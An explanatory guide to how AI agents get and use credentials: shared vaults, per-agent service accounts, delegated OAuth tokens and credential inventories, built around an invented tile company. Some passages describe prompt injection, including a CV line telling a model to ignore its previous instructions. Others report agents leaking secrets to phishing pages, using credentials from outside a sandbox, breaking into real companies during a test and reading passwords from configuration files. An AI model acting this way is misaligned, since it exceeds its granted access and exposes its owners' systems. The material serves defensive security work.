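# Credential handling for AI agents: shared password-manager vaults, service accounts and records of agent logins

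## What credentials an agent uses and why they are hard to protect

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, which are functions that read files, query databases, open web pages or send email. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents as hybrids of ordinary software and a model, usually with a memory of earlier work. Most useful actions take place in systems that belong to someone else, and those systems require proof of who is asking. Anything that supplies this proof, such as a password, an API key or a session cookie, is a credential. The confidential value inside a credential, such as the password's characters, is its secret.

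Companies managed credentials for software long before agents existed, and the tools for it are mature. Agents strain those tools because an agent that uses a credential decides what to do next by reading text, some of which is written by strangers.

### The kinds of credential

Many services ask for a password and a one-time code, the short number that an authenticator app displays. Under NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, the US standards institute's rules for signing in, the app and the service hold the same long-lived key (the seed), and each computes the code from that key plus a counter or the time. A person can read the code off a phone, but for an agent to sign in unattended, somebody has to store the seed where the agent's tools can reach it. Unlike the code, which expires quickly, the seed works until someone replaces it.

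A passkey replaces the shared secret with a pair of keys. The private key stays on the person's device, often in secure hardware, and signs a fresh challenge from the site. The browser supplies the site's address, so a passkey made for the real bank is useless on a fake one. But each use also requires a human gesture, such as a touch, and Ganesan (2026) points out in *Agent Authenticator* that this prevents agents from using passkeys directly. Agents therefore lack the best protection people have against fake login pages.

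An API key is a long random string that a service issues to a program, often with no expiry date. An OAuth token allows more control, because the account's owner approves the program's access and an authorization server then issues an access token for certain actions and a certain time. The example token in Jones and Hardt's (2012) *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* lasts 3,600 seconds and comes with a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens. NIST's *Session Management* warns that both tokens may stay valid long after the person has left the application.

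A session cookie is a secret that a service gives the browser after a successful login. The browser sends it back with each request, so no new login is needed until the session ends. For most purposes, someone with a copy of the cookie needs neither the password nor the one-time code. A private key proves identity by signing. Developers use private keys to log in to servers over SSH, the standard protocol for remote command lines. The key is never sent over the network, but it is often stored in a file, and a copy of the file works as well as the original.

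Jones and Hardt's standard also defines a bearer token as one that any holder can use in the same ways as any other holder. Such a token works from any machine, and API keys, passwords and ordinary session cookies behave the same way. Engineers can tie a token to a key that stays on one machine, which makes a stolen copy useless, but few agent tools do this. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Of these, 88% require credentials, 53% rely on fixed API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% use OAuth.

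How much a leak costs depends on how long the secret lasts. NIST's *Glossary* separates short-term secrets, which help a thief for a limited period, from long-term ones, which allow impersonation until someone resets them. (The same glossary reserves the word "credential" for the record that ties an identity to an authenticator. Most writing on agents uses the broader sense.)

### Authentication and authorization

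Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization determines whether that party may do what it asks. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) complain in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that people confuse the two, although they fail in different ways. The web's error codes show the difference. If an agent presents an expired token to accounting software, the software should answer with code 401, invalid token. If the token is valid but covers only invoices and the agent asks for payroll, the answer should be 403, insufficient scope. A credential's scope is the set of resources and actions it permits.

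A genuine token used within its scope passes both checks even when it is used for a purpose that nobody at the company intended, because neither check covers the reason for the request.

A vault is an encrypted collection of credentials with its own list of who may read or change it, and a shared vault is one that several people or agents can open. A service account is an account made for a program instead of a person. A service account in the vault lets an agent fetch secrets, while one in the accounting software lets it post invoices. Many companies don't create the second kind. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures showing that 21.9% of organizations treat agents as identities in their own right and 45.6% run them on shared API keys.

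### A company with three agents

Pellworth Ceramics is an invented company that sells tiles. It runs a bookkeeping agent, a coding agent that maintains the web shop, and a research agent that tracks competitors and prices. The bookkeeping agent uses five credentials and the other two use four each, which makes 13 agent-credential pairs. The bookkeeping and research agents share one mailbox password, so there are 12 distinct credentials.

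| Credential | Kind | Agent | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared mailbox password | Password | Bookkeeping and research | Reading and sending mail from the office address |
| Accounting token | OAuth token | Bookkeeping | Invoices and ledgers |
| Bank password | Password | Bookkeeping | First step of the bank login |
| Bank code seed | One-time-code seed | Bookkeeping | Second step of the bank login |
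| Payment-processor key | API key | Bookkeeping | Card payouts and refunds |
| Code-host token | Personal access token | Coding | The company's code repositories |
| Package-registry token | API token | Coding | Publishing the company's software packages |
| Server key | SSH private key | Coding | The web shop's server |
| Cloud key | API key | Coding | Cloud storage and databases |
| Search key | API key | Research | A paid web-search service |
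| Trade-journal password | Password | Research | A subscription website |
| Market-data cookie | Session cookie | Research | A price database, inside an employee's session |

Ten of the twelve credentials are bearer secrets, meaning that a thief could use the stolen string as it is. The other two, the bank code seed and the server key, need a small calculation first, which any laptop can do.

### One login, step by step

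On Monday the office manager asks the bookkeeping agent for Friday's bank statement. The model context (the text the model reads) contains the agent's standing instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the manager's request. In a simple set-up, with the tools and the browser on one machine, the login works as follows.

1. The model asks for an action. It writes a structured call, in effect "sign in to the bank with the vault entry named Bank", and the ordinary software around the model executes the call. So far no secret has moved. But if somebody earlier pasted the password into the chat or the standing instructions, the password is already in the context and the conversation history, and the model may copy it into the call, where the record of tool calls preserves it.

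2. A tool fetches the secrets. It opens the vault with a credential of its own, which comes on top of Pellworth's twelve. The bank password and code seed are now in the tool's memory. Many set-ups also put secrets in environment variables (settings that a program passes to the programs it starts) or in a configuration file, and other programs running under the same user account can often read those.

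3. The tool sends the password and a fresh code to a web address. Encryption protects them on the way, though not from the recipient: if the address belongs to a fake bank, the attacker now has the password. Programs that put a token inside the web address itself add another copy, because servers commonly log addresses. Jones and Hardt advise against the practice for that reason.

4. The bank answers with a session cookie. This is a new secret that was never in the vault, and the browser may save it to disk.

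5. The output returns to the model context. That means the text of the statement and also anything the tool printed along the way. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, studied add-on packages of instructions and code for agents and found that agent frameworks feed printed output to the model. A line that a programmer added for debugging, and that prints the password, thereby hands the password to the model. Error messages can do the same when they quote the failed request.

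6. The context outlives the task. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, list where its contents go next: conversation history, execution logs, memory stores, generated code and error reports. If an outside company hosts the model, the context goes there too. Engineers built most of these systems to keep and retrieve text, so a secret that enters them is hard to remove.

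A well-built tool keeps copies of the secret out of the context by adding it to the request outside the model's view. Steps 2 to 4 remain, since some program has to use the secret. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026), in *CapSeal*, argue that encrypted storage is not enough because secrets are most exposed when they are used, and an agent that holds a bearer credential can reveal it as easily as use it. The model can also rephrase or re-encode a secret it has read, so a filter that searches outgoing text for the exact string may miss it.

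Hiding a secret from the model does not stop an agent from misusing its access. Kenney and colleagues work for Corvic AI, which makes a vault that hides secrets from the model, yet they concede that an agent without any secret can still invoke an authorized but destructive operation. If Pellworth's payment-processor key permits refunds, the bookkeeping agent can issue them even if the key is hidden from the model.

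### Why secrets managers fit agents poorly

A secrets manager is a vault built for programs. A typical one is a nightly payroll job, whose code engineers have written and reviewed. Each night, the job fetches a database password when it starts and sends it to the same database. The secrets manager only has to check that the request comes from the payroll job, because the code determines what the job then does with the password.

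A successful identity check guarantees much less about an agent than about conventional software. Otsuka and colleagues point out that workload identity, the modern way for a program to prove what it is, shows that a trusted process is running but doesn't guarantee what the process will do next. In conventional software, the programming language and the access controls restrict where data can travel. Kim and colleagues describe an agent's data as flowing freely from any input to any output, including from a stranger's email to a payment request.

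Prompt injection exploits that path by planting text in something the agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a system that scores job applications. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview, and the model follows it. Databases had a comparable flaw, SQL injection, which engineers learned to close by strictly separating commands from data. David C doubts that the same fix will ever exist for language models, because a model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next. Filters and special training make an attack harder but don't rule it out. He advises designers to consider the worst an attacker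 could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to limit those tools with ordinary, non-AI controls.

The shared mailbox is the obvious place for an attacker to target Pellworth. Anyone who knows the office's email address can send text to the bookkeeping agent, which also has access to the bank and the payment processor. An attacker could exploit that access without seeing any secrets. Ganesan describes a real case from 2025 in which a malicious issue (a public bug report) on the code-hosting site GitHub led an agent to read private repositories and publish their contents. The agent's token covered every repository its user could access.

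Agents also send secrets to the wrong place without any planted command, because they choose their own actions. In *CredLeakBench*, Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues (2026) gave seven models invented account details and tested them on fake login pages in a closed environment. They counted a leak only when an agent submitted a value from the vault. When the user supplied a link and asked for a login, the best model, Claude Sonnet 5, leaked in 19.9% of phishing cases, and the worst, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in 76.7%. In another part of the test, the user asked only for a sorted inbox and never mentioned logging in. Every model still leaked sometimes, though less often. The rates included 1.8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 14.1% for GPT-5-mini and 40.1% for Qwen3.5-9B.

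The low figure for Opus is less reassuring than it looks, because the model left 88.3% of the genuine requests in the same inbox test undone. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the leaks mainly to agents rarely checking the destination unless told to, and treating a link from the user or from an email as approved. An agent may have to decide whether to trust a destination many times an hour, with nobody watching each step, whereas the payroll job never has to, because its code names the database.

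The coding agent's credentials are also hard to protect because it starts other programs, such as tests, build scripts and package installers, and safeguards inside the agent do not monitor what those programs do. Such programs usually have what security researchers call ambient authority. Chen and colleagues apply the term to agent add-ons, which inherit access to everything the host program can reach without anyone granting access to each credential. In 2025 attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular build tool. According to Ganesan, the packages harvested 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines and ran the AI command-line tools already installed there to search for more secrets. If Pellworth keeps the coding agent's four credentials in files or environment variables, an install script running under the same user account could read all of them.

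## Finding the credentials an agent can already reach

A malicious install script on the coding agent's machine would find more than the four credentials that Pellworth meant the agent to have. The agent and the programs it starts have ambient access to whatever its user account can read, whether or not anyone meant to grant it. *Remove standing access before AI agents exploit it* (Ramnath, 2026) lists environment variables, configuration files, mounted folders of secrets and, in some cases, credentials held in memory as examples. Ramnath writes for 1Password, which sells products for this problem, but this kind of access is ordinary operating-system behavior.

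Routine work can expose a credential even without an attacker. In an example from Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories*, someone asks an agent to connect a program to an outside service. The agent opens the project's .env file (a plain list of settings) to find the key's name, and reads the working key into its context too.

Some of the best figures on how many secrets are left on machines come from an attack known as Shai-Hulud 2, which spread through packages for JavaScript developers and collected secrets from the machines that installed them. For GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), analysts examined data from 6,943 of those machines and found 33,185 distinct secrets, at least 3,760 of which still worked. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. According to the counts in GitGuardian's chart, 44% of the machines held more than 10 secrets,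 but the text of the full report puts the share at about 30%. The company sells secret scanning and benefits from large numbers, and machines that installed an infected package are not a random sample. Still, the duplication suggests that deleting one copy of a secret may leave several others on the machine.

An inventory of the credentials an agent can reach should come before choosing a vault, because moving a key into a vault achieves little while the agent can still open a file that contains a copy.

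### What models do with credentials nobody gave them

Forgotten keys would matter less if agents reliably left them alone. Whether they do depends heavily on the model.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has measured how often models use credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed environment for running programs). The test had more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by getting out of the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) gives the share of scenarios in which each model used such credentials or files.

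| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |

The improvement is large, but 3.1% of 1,800 scenarios is still more than 50. The figures also combine credentials with files, so the rate for credentials alone could be much lower. The newest model's outputs more often included remarks suspecting a test than earlier models' outputs did, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real use harder to predict.

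Most of these scenarios had no permitted solution, which makes them harsher than ordinary work. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model exceeded its permissions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and that in these cases it was trying to finish the user's task. That motive is not very reassuring to someone taking inventory of credentials, because an agent blocked by a permission error has a reason to use a stronger key it finds in the next folder.

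The clearest cases outside the laboratory come from a testing mistake. In May 2026 Irregular, a company that evaluates models for AI developers, put Google's Gemini through a hacking exercise against a fictional company. The company shared its name with a real one, and the test environment had internet access by mistake. Gemini got into the systems of three real companies. It guessed a password in one case. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that in the other two it used credentials it found in public repositories. *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks* (The Business Times) adds that ordinary web searches for the company's name led the model to those repositories, and that the credentials in them belonged to other companies.

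Google says the model stopped in all three cases once it recognized real companies. Irregular confirmed that the same fault caused incidents with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes a Claude model that gained unauthorized access to three organizations.

These tests don't give a rate, because nobody has published the number of runs. According to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*, Google and Irregular also withheld the model version and the companies' names. Gemini was instructed to break in, unlike a bookkeeping agent. Still, the two repository cases show that a working key in a readable place was enough to get in. According to a commentary in SC Media, the fault lies with whoever left the keys there without revoking them, which seems right for those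 two cases.

The safest assumption is that an agent may use any credential it can read. Pellworth could switch to a cheaper or older model and get a very different rate of misuse without changing any files.

An agent can also expose credentials just by reading files. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a case from NordLayer, which sells network security to businesses. During a routine code review, a coding assistant couldn't find its configuration file and instead collected the computer's variables, including live passwords. It read entire configuration files in 10 sessions, exposing production passwords and tokens for HR systems. This is one anecdote from a vendor, and it rests partly on the assistant's own admission, which is weaker evidence than a log. But the repetition is plausible, because agents often start a session with no memory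 of the last one. A warning given in one session may not carry over to the next, so moving the file out of the agent's reach is a more lasting fix.

### Where to look

The search should run on the agent's own machine, under the user account that the agent uses. An administrator's account or a colleague's laptop will give a different list. The inventory should record names and locations but never the values, because a spreadsheet of working passwords would itself be a serious exposure. A person or an ordinary script should do the searching, since anything the agent reads stays in its context.

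1. Environment variables. Start a session the way the agent starts and list the variable names. A key that a developer once put in a terminal's startup file reaches the agent every time.

2. Configuration files. Search the project folder and the home directory for .env files, deployment settings and backups. Include files written for the agent or by it. The security vendor behind Radware's *The New .env* found hundreds of public projects with a live password or key in the instructions file that tells a coding agent the project's rules. Saved chat transcripts and agent memory files belong in the search as well.

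3. Command-line profiles. Tools for cloud platforms, code hosts and package registries often save a login in the home directory to spare the user from repeating it. These tend to be a person's own logins, with all of that person's rights. Check the SSH folder and the command history at the same time.

4. Browser sessions. An agent that drives a browser with an employee's profile has every session open in that profile, which may include email and the cloud console. Look for exported password lists too. Krebs on Security (2026) reported on an administrator at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, whose public repository contained a file of plaintext passwords with "Firefox-Passwords" in its name. The administrator had switched off GitHub's default block on publishing secrets.

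5. Repository history. Git, the usual tool for tracking changes to code, keeps earlier versions, so a password that someone deleted last year is probably still on the agent's disk. Scan the full history and not just the current files. Private repositories need it most: GitGuardian found at least one secret in 32.2% of internal repositories and 5.6% of public ones. Old copies count as well. The security firm Wiz examined 50 AI companies and found verified secrets on GitHub for 65% of them, many in deleted copies of repositories and in developers' own projects, as told in ITPro's *GitHub is awash with leaked AI company secrets* (2025).

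6. Tool-connection settings. Setup guides for MCP servers often show the key pasted straight into the settings file, and people follow the guides. GitGuardian found 24,008 distinct secrets in such files on public GitHub in 2025 and confirmed that 2,117 of them worked.

7. Text that the agent's tools can fetch. People paste keys into chats and tickets while they are fixing something urgent, and 28% of the internal incidents that GitGuardian recorded happened entirely outside code. For Pellworth's other two agents, the shared mailbox is the place to search. Access to it also brings access to any account that sends its password-reset links there.

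Automatic scanners help with most of this, but they miss a lot. The application-security company Apiiro searched public GitHub for a settings file that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, writes to the project folder. When a user approves a command and picks "don't ask again", Claude Code can save the exact command in this file, including any password typed into it. Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file, according to iTnews' *"Don't ask again" in Anthropic's Claude Code leaks developer secrets*. About 1% of them, 1,122 files, held at least one real secret, though Apiiro did not test whether the secrets worked. The scanner gitleaks flagged 564 of these files and TruffleHog flagged 643, but both missed 215.

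Scanners can miss a password in the middle of a command because they look for a provider's prefix or a long random string, and the password looks like an ordinary word. Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* also explains how the settings file becomes public. Claude Code tells Git to ignore the file, but that rule is stored in the developer's own settings and isn't shared with the project. It is worth running two scanners and then reading the agent's settings files by eye.

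### How long forgotten credentials keep working

Old credentials found in a search are worth checking because they may still work. The main evidence for this is GitGuardian's annual count. The company monitors public commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, matching known key formats and using a trained classifier to find passwords and other strings without a fixed format. In 2025 it found 28.65 million new secrets, 34% more than in 2024.

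That growth was slightly slower than the growth in public commits, which rose 42.7% in the same year, so leaked secrets per commit fell a little. Leaked keys for AI services grew much faster than the code did. GitGuardian counted 1,275,105 of them, up 81%. Better detection may explain part of the rise, since the company added many detectors for AI services during the year, although it also reprocessed earlier years with its updated methods.

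The same report is the source of a popular claim that code written with AI leaks secrets at twice the normal rate. Over all of 2025, 3.2% of commits co-authored by Claude Code exposed a credential, compared with 1.5% of all commits. The gap had closed by December, so the claim was out of date when the report appeared in March 2026.

In January 2026, GitGuardian retested the leaked secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022, and over 64% still worked. The sample presumably covers only services where the company can test a key automatically, so the figure for other secrets could be higher or lower. GitGuardian says teams leave old keys active because they are afraid of breaking whatever depends on them. An old credential in a repository's history therefore probably still works, and the person doing the inventory should treat it as valid until the service rejects it.

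### What to record and what to decide

The record of each credential found should include its owner, scope, age, last use and expiry date. The owner is a named person who knows what the credential is for. Age should be counted from the date the service issued the credential, since a file's date may only show when somebody copied it. Many services show when a key was last used. If one doesn't, the last use should be recorded as "unknown" and treated as a reason for suspicion.

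Scope is the easiest detail to get wrong because it can change after someone has written it down, so the scope to record is the one in the service's current settings. Google long treated its API keys for services such as Maps as billing identifiers and told developers to put them in public web pages. Truffle Security's *Google API keys weren't secrets but then Gemini changed the rules* reports that enabling the Gemini API in a project could give the project's existing keys access to it without warning. The company, another seller of secret scanning, found 2,863 such keys in a public archive of web pages. Willison (2026) notes that one belonged to Google and had been online since February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

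Most decisions are quick once those facts are written down. If the agent's work doesn't need a credential, it should be removed from the agent's reach, by deleting the copy or running the agent under a separate user account that cannot open the file. If the secret has also been in a repository, a shared file or the agent's context, deleting the copy is not enough, and the owner has to replace or revoke it. If the agent needs the credential but its scope is wider than the work requires, the scope should be narrowed. A credential should stay as it is only if it has an owner and a scope that fits. Its last use should be checked before it is revoked, because the web shop may depend on a key that looks abandoned.

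The list soon goes out of date, because one approved command can add a password to a settings file. Pellworth should repeat the search whenever someone connects a new tool, and every few months even if no one does.

### The coding agent's inventory

Pellworth's coding agent runs on the web developer's laptop, under the developer's user account. The developer spends an afternoon searching and finds ten credentials the agent can reach. The agent was meant to have only the first four in the table.

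| Credential | Where | Owner | Scope today | Age | Last use | Expires | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-host token | Environment variable | Developer | All repositories, read and write | 14 months | Today | Never | Narrow to the shop's repository |
| Package-registry token | Package tool's settings | Developer | Publishing every company package | 20 months | 5 weeks ago | Never | Narrow to one package |
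| Server key | SSH folder | Developer | Administrator login on the shop's server | 3 years | Today | Never | Narrow to a deployment account |
| Cloud key | Environment variable | None (creator left) | All storage and databases | 2 years | Today | Never | Assign an owner, narrow to the shop's storage |
| Cloud administrator login | Command-line profile | Developer | The whole cloud account | 26 months | Yesterday, by the developer | Never | Remove from reach |
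| Shop database password | .env file, saved command approval, repository history | None | All customer orders | 3 years | Today, by the shop | Never | Replace, delete all three copies |
| Payment-processor key | Old test configuration | Office manager | Payouts and refunds | 11 months | Today, by the bookkeeping agent | Never | Replace, use a test key here |
| Domain-registrar session | Browser profile | Developer | Redirecting the shop's web address | 9 days | 9 days ago | In 21 days | Remove from reach |
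| Design-tool key | Tool-connection settings | Former contractor | All design files | 8 months | 5 months ago | Never | Revoke |
| Maps key | The shop's public pages | Developer | Maps and, since spring, Gemini | 3 years | Today, by visitors | Never | Narrow to maps |

The intended credentials are too broad, but the most serious problems are among the other six. The administrator login makes the limits on the agent's own cloud key pointless, because the agent could use the login instead. The payment-processor key is a copy of the bookkeeping agent's, left over from a test of the checkout page. For 11 months, a compromised code package could have used it to issue refunds.

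Moving the agent to its own user account, with its own browser profile, removes its access to both the administrator login and the registrar session. After the other changes, the agent can read five credentials: the four intended ones, now narrower in scope, and the maps key, which any visitor to the shop can read.

The shop's server has to store the new database password somewhere, and an agent that uses the server key to log in as administrator could read it minutes after the replacement. So the developer has to restrict the key first and make sure that the deployment account can't open the file with the password. The code-host token also gives too much access, since until now it has opened every repository the company owns. The developer therefore has to search the histories of all those repositories for credentials, even for projects that the agent has never worked on.

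## Choosing between a shared vault, a person's login and an account for each agent

Pellworth has to decide how each agent should get its credentials and whose name it should work under. These are separate choices because an agent uses one identity to open the vault and another to sign in to a service.

Suppose Pellworth gives the research agent a service account in the vault that opens only the research credentials. The agent fetches the trade-journal password and signs in to the journal's website. The vault logs this under the research agent's name, but the journal logs it only under Pellworth's subscription, as it would if an employee had signed in. So when somebody mentions that an agent has its own account, it helps to ask whether that account is in the vault or on the website.

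The opposite mistake is to give each agent its own account at every service but store all the passwords in one vault that every agent can read. If Pellworth did this, the research agent could log in to the accounting software with the bookkeeping agent's password and change an invoice, and the software would record the change under the bookkeeping agent's name. An account identifies an agent reliably only if no other agent can read the account's credentials.

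### One vault for all the agents

A single shared vault takes the least work. Pellworth would create one vault with one service account and put that account's key on three machines. When the office manager changes a password, every agent gets the new one the next time it opens the vault, and a fourth agent would have the passwords it needs from the start. Pellworth has no security staff, so a simple arrangement that people keep up may serve it better than an elaborate one that they abandon. A shared vault is also an improvement on passwords scattered through .env files, because the company at least knows where its passwords are.

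The drawback is that each agent can read credentials it doesn't need. Three agents that can each read 12 credentials make 36 agent-credential pairs, but Pellworth's work needs only 13. Of the 23 surplus pairs, seven belong to the bookkeeping agent and eight to each of the others. An attacker who takes over any one agent gets all 12 credentials instead of the four or five it needs.

That count gives the search key and the bank password equal weight, which understates the problem. The research agent reads web pages written by strangers, so it is probably the easiest of the three to hijack through prompt injection. In a shared vault, it would have both halves of the bank login.

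Suppose, purely for illustration, that an attacker has a 5% chance of taking over each agent in a given year, independently of the others. With separate vaults, the bank password can leak only through the bookkeeping agent, so the risk of a leak is 5%. With a shared vault, it leaks if the attacker takes over any of the three agents, which has a probability of 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. Across all 12 credentials, the expected number of leaks per year is about 1.7 with a shared vault and 0.65 with separate ones. Assuming independence makes separate vaults look better, though. If all three agents use the same model and add-ons, one attack may work on all of them, and separate vaults then help much less.

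The gap also grows with the number of agents. If each of *n* agents needs *k* credentials of its own, the work requires *nk* agent-credential pairs, but a shared vault creates *n*²*k* because it gives every agent every credential. Ten agents with four credentials each need 40 pairs, and a shared vault creates 400.

### A person's login

Many websites have no way to register a program as a user. Others charge for each user, and some forbid automated use. A person's account may therefore be the only one available, or the only one the company has already paid for. A person's existing account also needs no setup, and somebody has usually thought about what that person should be allowed to see. When a coding assistant works beside a developer who reads every change, a record that names the developer is nearly accurate.

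Pellworth already does this in two places. The research agent's market-data cookie comes from an employee's session, and the developer made the coding agent's code-host token under a personal account.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post by two of the institute's identity specialists, argues against running an agent under a user's local account, because the agent can then impersonate the user and has broad access. This also undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out a transaction so that they can't plausibly deny it later. If the bookkeeping agent signs in as the office manager, she can claim that the agent made any disputed refund, and the payment processor's records can't show which of them did. She may also be unfairly blamed for something she never saw.

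Stopping the agent is also awkward, because Pellworth would have to change a password that an employee uses every day or end sessions that the employee needs. When the employee leaves and the company closes the account, the agent stops working, and the company may be tempted to reopen the account to restart the agent.

If a website bans automated users, an agent that logs in as an employee still breaches the terms. The borrowed login only hides the breach, and if the website's operator notices, they will suspend the employee's account.

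The same objections apply to the password manager itself. An agent that signs in to it as the developer can read whatever the developer can read, which may be much more than the 12 credentials in the shared vault.

### A vault account for each agent

Pellworth can give each agent its own vault and service account in the password manager without permission from any outside service. 1Password's documentation describes the usual features. The service accounts don't belong to an individual, an administrator chooses which vaults each account can open and what it may do there, and a usage report lists the items the account has accessed. A customer can create up to 100 service accounts, and Pellworth needs three.

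This reduces the 36 pairs to the 13 that are necessary. It takes an afternoon and adds two vault keys to look after. If Pellworth gives an agent the wrong credential, the mistake affects only that agent.

Two agents need the mailbox password. If Pellworth puts a copy in each vault, somebody will eventually update one and forget the other. A better solution is an extra vault that contains only this password and that only those two agents can open. Some products let one entry appear in several places. In Bitwarden, a password manager, an entry can belong to several collections (shared groups of entries), and a change in one place updates it everywhere.

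Bitwarden's own advice on agents is less strict. Luibrand, in *Use Bitwarden to keep track of your AI agents’ credentials*, a post on the company's blog, offers three methods:

- Put an agent's login and the credentials it uses into one folder or collection.
- Label the entries, for example with a name that starts with "AGENT" or with "#agent" in the notes, so that a search finds them.
- Create a separate Bitwarden account for managing agents, with its own vault, and share its master password with a team such as the IT department.

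All three help people keep track of credentials, which is the post's stated aim. In its main example, somebody had given the agent access to the outside services by hand, and the collection only listed that access. A label doesn't restrict what an agent can read. The separate account keeps agents' credentials apart from employees', but it holds all the agents' credentials together, and several people know its password. If Pellworth's agents opened the vault through that account, there would be 36 pairs again.

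Bitwarden's *AI agent identity management* takes the opposite line on shared accounts. It recommends a distinct identity and a responsible owner for every agent, because a shared account hides which agent did what. This is the better advice for agents that fetch their own credentials. (The page's remarks on compliance need checking elsewhere, since it presents SOC 2, an auditing standard from the US accountants' institute, as NIST's.)

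Dividing its vaults, however well, helps Pellworth only until an agent fetches a secret. The vault can record that the research agent took the trade-journal password at 9:02, but the journal holds the record of what the agent then did on the website, and that record is under the company's name.

### An account for each agent at each service

Separate accounts for each agent at the services fill that gap. The service can record the agent's name beside each action, and Pellworth can limit or close one agent's account while the others keep working. Separate accounts also help outsiders, because if an agent misbehaves in somebody else's system, the system's owner needs to know whom to call. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) encourages organizations to make agents' activity easy for third parties to attribute, according to Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*.

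Pellworth would need only 12 accounts to give each agent its own account on every service it uses, and several of those already exist. The company's 12 credentials belong to 11 services, since the bank needs two, and only the mail service is used by two agents. Where a service offers only one account for the whole company, a separate key for each agent is nearly as good, provided the service records which key was used for each request.

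The cost of a separate account depends on the service. A second API key is often free, while a subscription website may charge for a full seat. If the price database charged $50 a month, the research agent's own account would cost $600 a year, which is hard to justify if it only shows whether an agent or an employee looked up the price of floor tiles. A seat in the accounting software would be easier to justify, because a wrong entry there can cost more than the seat.

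Accounts also accumulate. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, which found 144 for every human identity. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six agencies in five countries, recommends that organizations keep a registry of approved agents and their keys, compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that isn't on it. Pellworth's inventory can serve as a registry if somebody adds each agent's name and owner, though a spreadsheet can't block access by itself.

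### Access that names the agent and the person

A borrowed login makes the agent look like the person, and an account of its own may leave out the person who asked for the work. Delegated access can record both. It builds on the OAuth approval behind the bookkeeping agent's accounting token, and puts two names in the token:

1. The office manager signs in to the accounting software and approves the agent's access to invoices and ledgers. The agent never sees her password.
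2. The authorization server issues a token that names the agent and the manager.
3. The agent sends the token with each request. The software checks both names and the scope before it acts, and can write both names in its records.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes which token fields should contain the names. For the bookkeeping agent, the fields might look like this.

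| Field | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| client_id | bookkeeping-agent | The agent that is acting |
| sub | office-manager | The person it is acting for |
| aud | accounting-software | The service that should accept the token |
| scope | invoices, ledgers | What the agent may use |

The agent should have only the permissions that the manager both holds and has approved for it. If she can see payroll but approved only invoices and ledgers, the agent can't see payroll. If she later loses access to the ledgers, the agent should lose it too. Pellworth can withdraw the approval without changing her password, and may not need to pay for another seat.

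South (2025) makes the general case for this arrangement in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops sign-in standards. South wants delegation to replace impersonation because services often log an agent's request as if the user had made it. The paper suggests putting the agent's name in a different field, "act" (for "actor"), so anyone searching records for agents has to find out which field each service uses.

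A token can also contain both names while the service's activity page displays only the person's. The simplest check is to have the agent make one harmless change and see whose name appears. Today, the coding agent's change would appear under only the developer's name, because its personal access token identifies only the developer.

Delegation has other limits. According to South, existing OAuth methods work well for an agent using several tools inside one organization, but have gaps when an agent crosses into other organizations or hands work to further agents. Otsuka and colleagues similarly conclude that OAuth handles one hand-over well, but that no deployed standard verifies a longer chain. The proposal by Kasselman and colleagues, who work for Amazon's cloud business, OpenAI and three security companies, is a draft rather than a finished standard. It dates from March 2026 and was due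 to expire on October 1, and Otsuka and colleagues note that it leaves important security questions open.

An agent sometimes works without a request from any one person. The bookkeeping agent, for example, might match payments to invoices every night. For such cases, Kasselman and colleagues let an agent obtain a token on its own behalf. The record then names only the agent, so Pellworth has to keep the owner's name in its registry. The research agent, by contrast, reports to the whole company. South found no popular protocol that supports an agent shared by a team, and advises matching an agent's permissions to those of the people who will read its output. Otherwise, a research agent with the director's access could put a confidential supplier discount into a report for all staff.

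### Directories that treat agents as users

Larger companies manage this through a directory, the central system that lists staff accounts and their rights. South names Microsoft Entra Agent ID and Okta's AIM as products that extend directories to agents. They are meant to let a company discover, approve and audit its agents through procedures like those it uses for employees. The agents' identities resemble ordinary service accounts, but the vendors designed them for agents that work across several organizations' systems.

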